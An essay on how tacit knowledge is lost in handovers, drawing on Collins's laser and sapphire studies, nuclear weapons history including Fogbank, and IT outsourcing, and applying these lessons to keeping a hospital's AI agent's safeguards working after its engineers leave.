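The device was a Transversely Excited Atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. It gets its energy from an electrical discharge through the gas. In the late 1960s many laboratories were raising the gas pressure in such lasers to get a more powerful beam. The laser needs an even discharge, but at higher pressures the current tends to jump across the gas in an arc, like a small lightning bolt. Nobody announced a laser that worked above about half an atmosphere until early 1970, when a Canadian defence laboratory revealed that it had first run one in 1968.

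The Canadians had sent the current through in pulses too short for an arc to form. They had also sent it across the laser's axis instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. Their first design, the pin-bar laser, was named for the shape of its electrodes. A later design, the double discharge laser, used a small preliminary discharge to prepare the gas for the main one. The equipment for either cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that a laser laboratory would have anyway. Someone who had built a pin-bar laser before could build another in a few days, but a double discharge laser might take several weeks because of the machining.

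In the summer of 1971, Collins set out to find everyone in Britain who had built a TEA laser or was trying to. He asked at each laboratory for the names of others and found seven: two government laboratories and five university departments. To check that he hadn't missed any, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through research grant applications and searched for articles that cited the original papers. The questionnaire turned up three laboratories, the grant applications four and the article search one, all of which he already knew about. He interviewed members of all seven at length, usually with a tour of the equipment, and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. He gave the laboratories invented names, such as "Origin" for the Canadian one and "Grimbledon" for the British defence laboratory.

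A TEA laser suits this kind of study because its builder can easily tell whether it works. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that the infrared beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. He had more trouble with gravitational-wave detectors, which he studied for comparison. Physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should be detecting anything, so he couldn't tell who had learned to build one.

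### How the technique travelled

Collins compared physicists whose laser worked with physicists who had built something that looked like a laser but wouldn't fire. Apart from the inventors, everyone with a working laser had spent time with somebody else who had one, and the people with failed lasers had not. He calls this "a very clean result" in Fetz and Collins's *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (2018). The result is less clean in the 1974 paper, where laboratories often failed even after a first visit and went back for more visits and phone calls.

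Documents mainly let physicists know what others had achieved. Most British scientists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, because a journal had rejected Origin's first article as not particularly interesting. A more detailed formal article followed in June, but it didn't contain enough information to build a laser. Several groups tried to build one from written sources, including unpublished drafts and internal reports, and failed. Some authors deliberately withheld information. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it", but never enough for anyone else to do it.

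Collins mapped 12 links through which laboratories got the information they used for their early lasers. Four involved somebody moving for a long period, for example on a fellowship or student placement. The other eight relied on visits and phone calls, so a long apprenticeship wasn't always necessary. The number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on its existing expertise.

Every laboratory that passed on the technique had a working laser. Physicists twice told Collins of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

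Even the experts didn't fully understand the device. The double discharge laser came about by accident, when researchers placed trigger wires near the electrodes to disturb the electric field. The discharge improved, but for different reasons than they expected. One physicist had four theories of how such lasers worked, all contradicting each other. A British group outside the original seven built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser, but it didn't work. They couldn't explain why and gave up. According to another physicist, laboratories rarely demonstrated their big lasers because the lasers worked perhaps one day in five.

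A chapter of Collins's later book, *Changing Order*, describes an experienced builder making a second laser. The builder already has the skill and needs no instruction from anyone else. If the new laser fails, the likely cause is an unnoticed difference between the two devices, and the builder can compare it with the first.

### Long leads and banister rail

On a circuit diagram of the laser, a line joins the top electrode to a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The capacitor is big and heavy, so a builder working only from the diagram would naturally put it on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode. Collins told Physics Today that lasers built this way failed because the lead was too long. Builders who had visited a laboratory with a working laser copied its complicated metal frame, which held the capacitor close to the electrode.

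The long lead had too much inductance, which is a circuit's opposition to changes in current. If a voltage *V* acts across an inductance *L*, the current *I* grows at the rate

dI/dt = V/L

A longer lead has a higher inductance, and doubling the inductance halves the rate at which the current can rise. This matters in a TEA laser, which depends on very short pulses. But the length of a line on a circuit diagram doesn't show how long the lead should be, so builders working from the diagram had no reason to keep it short.

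Visitors could see the frame and copy it without anyone in the room knowing why it mattered. In a similar example from the 1974 paper, a researcher at Origin noticed that another laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people then considered insignificant. He noticed this only because of his previous experience. Likewise, everyone can see the hospital's rate limit, but nobody knows that it protects patients.

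Builders worried about precision that the electrodes didn't need. One version of the double discharge laser had electrodes with a curved surface called a Rogowski profile. The laboratory that developed it gave others equations for the curve and the impression that it had to be machined very accurately. One laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another British laboratory had made rough shapes with templates and a file, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

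### Honest answers to the wrong questions

No one Collins interviewed reported being refused outright when asking to visit a laboratory, and nearly all said their own was open to anyone. They protected their work in less obvious ways. One scientist visited a laboratory that was using its laser to damage mirrors, and saw roughly what the equipment looked like but not how it did the damage. Other hosts answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. One claimed to have told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Visitors who don't know that a detail matters won't ask about it, so the host can hold it back and still seem open. Collins got people to admit to this only through detailed technical questioning.

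He attributes most of this to competition. Small university groups worried that larger laboratories would pick up their ideas and develop them faster. Grimbledon was far enough ahead of the universities to have little to fear from them, and it became the main source of help for the rest of the country. But the enquiries became a burden, and Grimbledon grew less accessible. One of the laser's inventors had to stop development for a year because of demands for conference talks and lectures, and calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles.

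The British universities could have spared Grimbledon some of this by helping each other, but they rarely did. In eight of the 21 possible pairs of British laboratories, the two hadn't heard of each other in connection with TEA lasers. The laboratories learned each other's names from Collins's interviews, and he later deliberately told one about useful progress at another, but they made no new contacts.

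Personal ties mattered much more. Eleven of the 12 links between laboratories built on earlier exchanges of information or on direct or indirect acquaintance. One North American link existed because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other laboratory. The remaining link began with a letter to strangers and was fragile until students went to work at the laboratory providing the help.

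### Better articles and a more mature technology

Collins studied seven laboratories and one device, a narrow basis for general claims about how knowledge spreads, and he concedes that his example was probably unusually favourable to his argument. The field was new, so scientists hadn't picked up its tricks during their training. It was also experimental, so much of the skill was visible in equipment he could look at.

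A more serious doubt is that the failures may show only that the early articles were poor instructions, if scientists wrote them mainly to claim credit and deliberately left things out. A fairer test would use instructions by someone who was trying to help. Collins describes one such article in a footnote. It had scale drawings, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and directions for making a tool to machine the electrodes. An American university laboratory decided to build a laser from it, but first phoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, it decided to have the electrodes made from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins published before he knew the outcome, but even a success would not have shown that the document alone was enough, because the laboratory had also learned from the call.

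He also accepts that somebody could reinvent the laser without any instructions. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were at most six months behind Origin in building a double discharge laser, although the simpler pin-bar design doesn't seem to have occurred to them. Skilled people can therefore sometimes work out for themselves what nobody passes on to them, but they have to repeat the work.

The technology also became easier to learn. In *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system*, Maggs (1976) tried to bring together everything known by 1974 about designing these lasers for practical use. Two Canadian firms were already manufacturing them by the time of Collins's study, though only one British laboratory had bought one, after failing to build its own. Hackaday's *How About a Nice Cuppa TEA Laser* (2020) called TEA lasers "dead easy to make", though hobbyists use air or nitrogen instead of carbon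 dioxide, so theirs isn't the device that Collins studied. Still, some of the difficulty in 1971 probably came from how new the technology was. Documents are least reliable while their writers are still finding out what matters, and many AI deployments are at that stage now.

### Sapphire in Moscow and Glasgow

In physics, this stage can last a long time. Gravitational-wave detectors need mirrors made of a material that keeps ringing for a long time after a knock, because such a material vibrates at a very pure pitch and adds less noise to the signal. Physicists measure this property as a quality factor, *Q*. If a crystal rings at frequency *f*, and its vibrations shrink to about 37% of their original size in time *τ*, then

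Q = π × f × τ

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a group at Moscow State University that had claimed for about 20 years to have measured *Q* values of up to 400 million in sapphire at room temperature. The crystals vibrated around 40,000 times per second, so at that *Q* the vibrations would take about 53 minutes to shrink to 37% of their initial size. Teams elsewhere, including at Caltech and Stanford, had never measured a *Q* above about 50 million, at which the same decay takes less than seven minutes. Some in the West doubted the Russian results, while others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals.

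Members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week working in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it but never got a reading much above 20 million. When they emailed him about it, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and found that this piece wasn't as good as he had said.

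The Glasgow group still trusted Checkhov because they had seen him correctly predict that a change would make a reading worse. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire and worked with them for 90 hours in a week. In mid-June they measured a *Q* above 100 million. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Most of Checkhov's techniques were simple. He hung the crystal from a very short silk thread, whereas the Glasgow group had used longer steel piano wire. For trial runs he spent half as long pumping air out of the chamber, so he could do more of them. He greased the thread with lard or by running it across his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied the ear method but found it worked only for people with the right kind of skin.

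Some of this was already in print. A book by members of the Moscow group recommended a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal, and included a diagram with a very short thread. But readers couldn't tell how much fat to use, and they could easily take the diagram for a rough sketch. They needed to see somebody use the information before they knew how literally to take it.

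Checkhov also taught the Glasgow group patience. They used to accept a reading if it came out the same several times in a morning, but he would keep making tiny adjustments for days. Collins therefore suggests that scientists publish how hard a result was to get. In his made-up example, the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, while later ones take around seven runs each. An embedded engineer could note how many versions of a prompt failed before one passed its tests, so that a successor wouldn't expect to replace the prompt in an afternoon.

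A group could also get the result without a visit. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian measurements with a tungsten wire. Trusting Checkhov was also fairly safe, because mistakes in this experiment nearly always make *Q* too low. A careless safety test, however, tends to miss faults, which makes the agent look safer than it is. A customer who relies on an engineer's word that an agent passed its tests is therefore taking a bigger risk than the Glasgow group did.

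### Applying the laser study to AI handovers

A customer can copy the code, prompts and permission list of its AI deployment exactly instead of building from an article. It therefore avoids small errors like a lead that is slightly too long, and it needs no manual skill like Checkhov's with grease. Its system is also still running the day after the engineers leave, whereas a laser laboratory started without a working laser. The laser study is therefore a poor guide to how well a customer can keep an unchanged system going. It is more relevant when somebody has to change the system or adapt it to new circumstances, which can make even an exact copy unsafe.

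Anyone who changes a deployment needs to know which of its features matter, and the laser builders often didn't know this about their lasers. If the hospital's staff raised the rate limit to send reminders faster, they would repeat the mistake of the builder who put the capacitor on the bench. They could also repeat the electrode mistake, for example by having a nurse approve every routine reminder because the engineers once gave the impression that this was essential. The nurse would then have less time for messages that need careful reading.

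The hospital would also find it harder to notice a mistake than a laser builder would. A laser with too long a lead doesn't fire, so its builder knows something is wrong and can keep trying. An agent with a weakened safeguard still books appointments and answers patients. A filter that blocks nothing for a month may be broken, or there may have been nothing to block. In this respect a safeguard is more like the gravitational-wave detectors that Collins couldn't assess.

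Trying to rebuild part of the system could reveal some of the missing knowledge. *Replication after Collins* (2025), an ethnography of psychologists who repeat earlier studies, found that replication makes researchers reflect on the role of skill and experience, and on what counts as the same experiment. Customers' staff might likewise learn what to ask by setting up a copy themselves while the engineers are still there to answer.

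The engineers' incentives determine whether they would volunteer what the staff forgot to ask. An AI lab and a hospital aren't rivals, and like Grimbledon, the lab is far ahead and has little to fear from explaining how things work. It may also become harder to reach, as Grimbledon did, once its engineers are busy with other customers. But if the hospital hands the deployment to another vendor, that vendor may compete with the lab for future work. The departing engineers could then answer every question truthfully and still leave out something important.

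A consultancy's project manager who has all the documents but has never configured or tested the system would probably be a poor teacher, as were the people who had all the details of a laser but had never built one. But most of the links between the laser laboratories didn't require anyone to move for long, so a customer whose staff already have some experience with AI systems may manage with a few visits and a number to call, as long as somebody at the AI lab still remembers the deployment.

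## How nuclear weapons knowledge was lost, rebuilt and changed

Eventually the engineers who worked on a deployment will have changed jobs, and nobody at the AI lab will remember it. The customer may not notice that it needs those engineers until it has to rebuild something. Nuclear weapons laboratories have had this problem for decades, because their products can outlast the careers of the people who designed them. Since 1992 the United States has also had to maintain its warheads without underground tests.

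### The argument that weapons could be uninvented

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons might be uninvented, in an article that MacKenzie (1996) reprinted almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*. They thought that designing and making a weapon takes tacit knowledge, which people mostly learn by working with each other. The usual view is that anyone with the right materials can build one once the physics is in print. If all such work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge might die out. A later generation would still have the diagrams and the old weapons, but couldn't simply copy them and would in effect have to invent the weapons again. MacKenzie and Spinardi also made the case to newspaper readers, in terms of lost practical skills, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

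The founders of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos expected an easy job. One eminent physicist advised a friend not to join, because assembling a bomb would be "easy and obvious" once somebody had produced the material for it. The first staffing plan called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify one of the materials on site, but much of it came from practical problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

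This doesn't prove that the missing knowledge was tacit, because Los Alamos may just have lacked explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering. MacKenzie and Spinardi doubt this explanation, but admit that historians of the project weren't looking for the difference between tacit and explicit knowledge.

### Designers and their computer codes

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, and kept to unclassified matters. The designers told them that computer programs, which they called codes, hadn't replaced judgement. If software could absorb a designer's judgement, it should have done so at these laboratories, which had always had the world's fastest computers and, by the late 1980s, had codes of between 100,000 and a million lines.

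Every code was an approximation, which designers adjusted until it matched past test results. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured result came within 25% of it. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Designers therefore needed a feel for which parts of a code to trust, which they acquired by working with senior colleagues and seeing their own predictions fail. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". A newcomer with a suitable physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. By one estimate, the country had about fifty good designers, down from a peak of eighty around 1976.

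Designers also used this judgement to decide which defects in weapon parts mattered. Some of the thousands of parts in a weapon arrive with a nick or a scratch, and throwing them all away would cost too much, so the factories sent descriptions of the damage to the laboratories and asked for a decision. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each type of weapon. An embedded engineer who can tell whether a model's odd reply is harmless or worrying has a similar skill.

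Some of this testimony was self-serving, since many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests and saying that computers couldn't replace tests helped their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the few laboratory members who favoured a ban also accepted the role of tacit knowledge. The computer specialists they interviewed didn't defend the codes either, though they might have been expected to. The older designers could also point to their own experience of 1958, when the United States stopped testing for about three years and some senior people left before it resumed. "You start[ed] to believe your calculations," one interviewee said, adding that young people believed them even more once the old-timers had gone. Then an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on many of their weapons.

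The designers' confidence had grown while they had less and less to base it on. A customer's staff could become overconfident in the same way about their test set, the stored inputs and acceptable outcomes they use to check a deployment after a change. Each pass makes them trust the test set a little more, even though the engineer who knew which kinds of message it omits may have left a year ago.

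### Copying a weapon from a description

If documents were enough, a country with a detailed description of a working weapon should have been able to build its own much faster than the inventors did. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the programmes whose histories were best known.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Significant contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier weapon |
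|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | Apparently not |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | Apparently not |

The Soviet team had a description and a fairly detailed diagram from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people to staff the design centre. Officials questioned the number, but he ended up needing several times as many. Khariton later said that the stolen information hadn't much reduced the experimental work, and that his staff had to repeat all the calculations. The team did save effort by concentrating on an approach it knew had worked.

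Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. They had left their papers behind under an agreement with the Americans, so they wrote a manual from memory. Britain still took longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, partly because money was short and other parts of the government were slow to release skilled staff. The returning scientists had also each worked on only some parts of the American project, so they could list the components but often didn't know how to make them. A customer that hires one of its former embedded engineers could have the same trouble if another engineer set up the part that breaks.

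The British did not end up with a copy either. American crews had finished assembling the weapon on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete one. They decided to do the last step in flight, which forced them to change the design twice. A customer can have the same problem with software when it copies a configuration exactly, then applies a sensible rule of its own that is incompatible with the rest.

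The figures in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because each country also had to produce the nuclear material, and some put far more people and money into the work than others. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore don't try to estimate how long the design alone takes. They also report facts that count against their argument. Every overseas programme's first test seems to have succeeded, which is surprising if the knowledge was so hard to acquire. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the Americans had.

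The failures came at Livermore, even though its staff could read Los Alamos's data and drawings. Its first test, in 1953, was so weak that it left the tower under the device standing, and the laboratory had no success until its fourth test, in 1955. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs, so its failures are better evidence of the difficulty of trying something new than of the limits of documents.

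MacKenzie and Spinardi also considered whether modern equipment had made the old skills unnecessary. Iraq bought a lot of specialised machinery and software in the 1980s and searched the open literature thoroughly, but by 1991 it still had no weapon. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had set the programme back, and inspectors thought a lack of skilled people had also slowed it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

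An American experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite. Livermore tested whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. It picked three postdoctoral physicists for their ignorance of the subject, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, and had them use only unclassified sources. They produced a credible design. MacKenzie mentions reports of undergraduates at Princeton and MIT who drafted roughly feasible designs in the same way.

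The experiment counts against the view that design knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced designers, because three people with no apprenticeship replaced a good deal of it by reading and calculating. But they were trained physicists, and they knew that the task was possible, which MacKenzie and Spinardi consider a great help in itself. The three also stopped at a design, while in the national programmes much of the trouble came afterwards, when engineers tried to make the parts. The experiment therefore fits the idea that later generations would have to reinvent the weapon, and suggests that the work on paper would be the easier part.

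In software, the design is much closer to the finished product. An engineer who has written a permission list and a prompt has already built most of the configuration, so a capable newcomer could probably produce a decent general one from published guidance, as the physicists did from published physics. But physics is the same everywhere, while a configuration also has to fit local facts that aren't published, such as that the hospital's calendar feed runs a day late or that weekend patients describe their symptoms to the booking agent. The newcomer would have to learn these at the hospital, possibly by making the same mistakes as the first engineers.

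### The loss and recovery of Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material used in some American warheads. Its composition and function are classified, but some details of the trouble the United States had making it again are public.

The original plant closed after the last W76 warhead was finished in 1989, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, dates the decision to stop production to the early 1990s. Nobody expected to need more, so workers dismantled the production facilities, except for a small pilot plant. The people who had run the facilities retired or took other jobs.

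In 2000 NNSA decided to start again, because it planned to refurbish the W76 to serve on submarines for another few decades. It knew this would be difficult. It had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost all the staff who understood it had left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Record-keeping elsewhere in the weapons complex was much better. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of notebooks, reports and welding procedures from Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made warhead parts until 1989. Fogbank production left no such archive, or at least none that NNSA could rely on.

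NNSA sensibly planned to open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process before full production. Until then, staff would practise in the pilot plant. The agency would also look for a substitute material that was easier to make.

Little of this went as planned. The new plant opened about a year late, leaving NNSA only half the planned time to relearn the process. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003 when NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and only part of it resumed in 2004. NNSA dropped the substitute early on, partly because the Navy preferred a material that had already been used in nuclear tests, and partly because NNSA had made Fogbank before and was sure it could again. A review of its previous warhead project had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often a false assumption.

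In March 2007 the staff found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" didn't solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which only $22 million went on fixing the production problems. Another $23 million paid for developing the substitute after all. The remaining $24 million kept the assembly plant on standby, and some of it went on maintaining the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble while NNSA relearned how to make the material.

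According to a 2009 Los Alamos journal article summarised by TWZ, NNSA's staff reconstructed the process from historical records and built a modern plant to run it. The new Fogbank was purer than the original, but it didn't work as the warhead needed it to because one of the impurities in the old material had been essential. The staff changed the process to put that impurity back, and NNSA approved the revised version in 2008.

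Historic Mysteries, a popular history site, adds that the new plant used cleaning steps that hadn't existed when Fogbank was first made, and that these removed the source of the impurity. The site says the original makers didn't know the impurity mattered. If so, they couldn't have written this down or told their successors.

### Lost knowledge or poor management

Fogbank quickly became a political example. Some people used it to argue that the weapons complex was losing expertise and that the country should design new warheads while it still could. Opponents of new warheads blamed the managers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work* (2009) argued that GAO had found a badly managed programme, not a shortage of expertise. In a later post, the Center accepted that the missing workforce was partly to blame, but blamed poor planning and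 incompetence as much, "if not more". Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* took the recovery as proof that NNSA had only needed to give the job some priority.

GAO provides plenty of evidence for them. The manager of the warhead programme had no authority over construction of the plant on which the schedule depended. A dispute over which safety rules applied dragged on, and NNSA imposed stricter ones late on. The plant opened about a year late, and GAO points out that the warhead was delayed by almost exactly the same amount.

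NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything important. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency insists that it "did not lose the recipe" and describes the trouble as normal for any complicated new production line, though it concedes that retirements made the job harder. The agency had an obvious interest in looking competent, but its denial may be accurate in a narrow sense. NNSA could have had the whole recipe as the original makers understood it and still have made bad Fogbank by following it.

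The two explanations are also more compatible than their supporters suggest. Better managers would have opened the plant on time and kept the pilot plant running. The staff would still have met the bad batches, but probably earlier, with more time to find the cause. Management strongly affected how much harm the gap in knowledge did, but the gap existed before the programme started.

$69 million is not an enormous price for recovering the knowledge. It is less than 3% of the $2.7 billion that NNSA estimated for the whole W76 refurbishment in its 2006 baseline, although GAO complained that the agency changed its accounting so often that nobody could be sure of the real cost. The $69 million also excludes the new plant. A hospital would have no emergency programme or national laboratories to call on. It might still be able to rebuild a forgotten safeguard, but it would first have to notice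 the failure and then find someone with time to investigate it.

### Knowledge that depends on several specialties

Benjamin Sims is a sociologist at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories MacKenzie and Spinardi studied. In his reply to them, he argues that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread across many specialties and depends on their working together. It also changes over time, so the number of retired designers is a poor measure of what a laboratory knows.

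Nuclear weapons work is divided among many sites and kinds of worker. GAO describes three design laboratories and four factories, each responsible for different parts or for assembling them. MacKenzie and Spinardi also describe machinists whose skill affected the result and production workers who filled gaps in the specifications.

GAO's audit also describes specialties failing to work together on another weapon, the B61 bomb. NNSA was testing it against a military requirement from the 1960s and found that an old plastic part didn't perform well enough under some of the conditions. It spent $11 million trying to develop a better plastic, without success. The military command responsible could have said at the start that those conditions no longer applied, but it took two years to tell NNSA that the requirement was unnecessary and another two to change it. The requirement was written down,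 but NNSA didn't hear soon enough from the people who knew that the reason for it had gone.

A deployment can fail in the same way even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose the hospital's nurses notice on Tuesday that the agent's replies have become too reassuring, and the IT staff know that the model was updated on Monday night. Engineer A used to talk to both groups and would have connected the two facts. After A leaves, the nurses may conclude that patients are asking easier questions, and the IT staff may never hear about the replies.

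Sims also points to the growth of stockpile surveillance, the regular inspection of stored weapons for signs of ageing. While the United States was still designing new warheads, it could replace old ones before they aged much, so designers had less reason to study ageing. After testing ended in 1992, it decided to keep its existing warheads indefinitely, so it needed to know what happens to their parts over decades. Some of the earlier designers' knowledge has been lost, but their successors know things about old weapons that the earlier designers never had to learn.

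The effort to recover lost knowledge about Fogbank also produced some new knowledge. In 2000 the computer models at Los Alamos weren't good enough to show that a substitute would behave like Fogbank, but by 2007 they had improved enough to give the laboratory more confidence in one. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to how it preserves, protects and shares knowledge, including changes to how it teaches weapons work.

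It's hard to say whether the gains make up for the losses. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation claimed in 2009 that the country knew more about its warheads, and had more confidence in them, than when it was testing. The designers who remembered 1958 would have been wary of the claim about confidence, and the B61 programme gives them some support. NNSA assumed that it could get one component right using computer models and that physical tests would confirm this, so it left no time to repeat them. Some of the tests failed. Reviewers at the other design laboratory and the Air Force wanted to delay production, but NNSA went ahead.

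People can also gain new knowledge after a handover. Nurses who have read the agent's conversations for a year will have seen failures that A and B never saw, and they may understand the patients' side of the system better than any engineer did. But they may not be able to change a setting safely, because they won't know from the conversations what it was protecting against. Ritchie (2023) makes a related point about permanently dismantling a weapons complex in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. He treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of the process, alongside the breakdown of institutions and materials. Losing skills is a weak barrier on its own, since people can relearn them if the institutions and materials are still in place.

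### Properties that work for reasons nobody knows

Most of the losses in these histories were reversible. Khariton's staff repeated the calculations, the British worked out how to make the parts, and NNSA managed to make Fogbank again. But the record is biased, because nobody can write a case study of a weapon, or an AI deployment, that lost a useful property without anyone noticing. People wrote about Fogbank because the bad batches failed and somebody found out why.

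The missing impurity also differs from the problem with the laser, whose builders could learn by visiting someone with a working one. NNSA could have interviewed every retired Fogbank worker for a month without hearing about the impurity, if none of them knew that it mattered. Having them on the production line might have helped more, because workers who kept using the same ingredients and cleaning methods would have kept making good Fogbank, as long as no one improved the process in a way that removed the impurity.

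The improvement caused the damage. In 1995, over a decade before the bad batches, MacKenzie and Spinardi had quoted a warning that "'improved' parts often have new, unexpected failure modes". According to the same warning, remade weapons are never quite the same as the originals, because suppliers disappear and new safety rules forbid old materials.

An AI deployment could also have a flaw that turns out to be useful, as the impurity was. Suppose the hospital's first model tends to ramble when a patient's message is alarming. Its longest replies exceed the limit for a text message, so the system rejects them and puts the conversation in a queue for the booking staff, who pass anything medical to a nurse. Nobody designed this as a safeguard, and the engineers regard the rejected replies as a nuisance. Then an updated model arrives that writes short replies that always fit. Complaints fall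 and the queue empties. The urgency filter still catches most of the serious messages, but the ones it misses no longer reach a person through the queue.

Engineers A and B couldn't have warned the hospital about this or about the rate limit. The hospital might have found it by sending a month of old messages through both models and comparing which ones reached a nurse. That would only work if somebody had kept the messages and could still run the old model. Somebody would also need to count the messages that reached a nurse, whereas the obvious check after an update is whether the replies have improved.

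NNSA learned that the purer Fogbank was unsuitable while it was still in the factory, because the material had to meet requirements before it could go into a warhead. The hospital wouldn't have an equivalent check. The agent with the tidier replies would pass any test of its writing and go straight into use with patients.

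## What IT outsourcing shows about handovers between vendor and client

Companies hand over software far more often than people pass on the skill of making a laser or a warhead. Since the 1990s, many companies have paid outside vendors, often in another country, to build or maintain their IT systems. Researchers call the paying company the client, and they have followed some handovers closely enough to see who learned what, and from whom.

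A handover can go in three directions. When a client first outsources a system, its own staff teach the vendor's staff. When it changes vendors, the old vendor's staff have to teach a competitor's. When it takes the work back, which researchers call backsourcing, the vendor's staff teach the client's.

The departure of embedded engineers most resembles backsourcing, where a client takes outsourced work back, because the vendor's staff know the system and the client's staff have to run it. But a backsourcing client once did the work itself, whereas a hospital with its first AI agent has never run one. The hospital does have one advantage, because its staff never stopped booking appointments and talking to patients and so still understand the agent's job.

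Knowledge transfer from client to vendor and from one vendor to another also matters. Engineers A and B had to learn how the hospital works before they could configure anything, and the hospital may later want another firm to look after the agent. Most of the research is about transfer from client to vendor, so the evidence is thinnest on transfer from vendor to client, which embedded engineers' customers most need to know about.

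### From reading documents to working alone

A handover usually starts with documents and presentations. The newcomers then watch the experts work, do some of the work under supervision, and take it over alone. *Knowledge Transfer in IT Service Provider Transition* describes a similar sequence between two vendors. The old vendor passes on its documents, applications and code, the two maintain the system together for a while, and then the new vendor takes full responsibility. Amazon's plan for training its customers' engineers follows the same pattern.

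Krancher and Dibbern (2012), in *Learning Software Maintenance Tasks in Offshoring Projects*, use cognitive load theory, from psychology, to explain why this order makes sense. People can handle only two or three new items of information at once. If a task involves more, they may struggle through it but learn little. Watching an expert reduces the load because the newcomer sees the whole solution. Later, the expert might design a change and leave the newcomer to implement it. As newcomers learn, they can take on harder tasks with less help.

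In 2005 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO announced a $1.2 billion outsourcing contract with five vendors, including the Indian firm Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). *Expertise Management in a Distributed Context*, by Oshri, Kotlarsky and colleagues, uses 52 interviews to describe how TCS took over its part. One TCS team learned the bank's systems in Amsterdam and passed on its knowledge to a second team in Mumbai. Everyone in Mumbai had a counterpart in Amsterdam with the same role. The Amsterdam team filled in standard templates, which made it easier for the Mumbai team to spot omissions. The Mumbai team then had to "play back" what it had learned by explaining it to the Amsterdam team and solving problems from the bank.

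The researchers studied a single successful vendor and had no similar project without templates or matching roles for comparison. The vendor also had the money and time for two parallel teams. A hospital might have only one IT employee who can learn from A, and that person has other work.

Handovers between companies also tend to take longer than AI vendors plan for. Krancher and Dibbern followed each of their five cases for three to five months, and *Exploring the Transition Phase in Offshore Outsourcing* describes a project that moved from a European client to an Indian company over four years. Amazon's engineers, by contrast, visit for 45 days at a time. But an agent that handles one kind of work may be much simpler than a bank's IT system, so its new owners may need less time.

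### Knowledge that is specific to one client

Some handovers cost far more than others. Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, looked for the reasons in six projects at a large German bank. They interviewed 27 people, including staff on both sides. They wanted to know why outsourcing so often saves less than clients expect:

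saving = previous cost − payments to the vendor − the client's extra costs

The extra costs come mainly from the time the client's staff spend teaching the vendor, writing specifications, and coordinating and checking the work. The bank hardly tracked this time, so the researchers estimated the costs from interviews.

| Project | Knowledge specific to the bank | Complaints about vendor staff leaving | Bank's extra costs |
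|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the current-account system | High | No | High |
| New billing system for corporate customers | High | Yes | High |
| Maintaining an old payment platform | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high |
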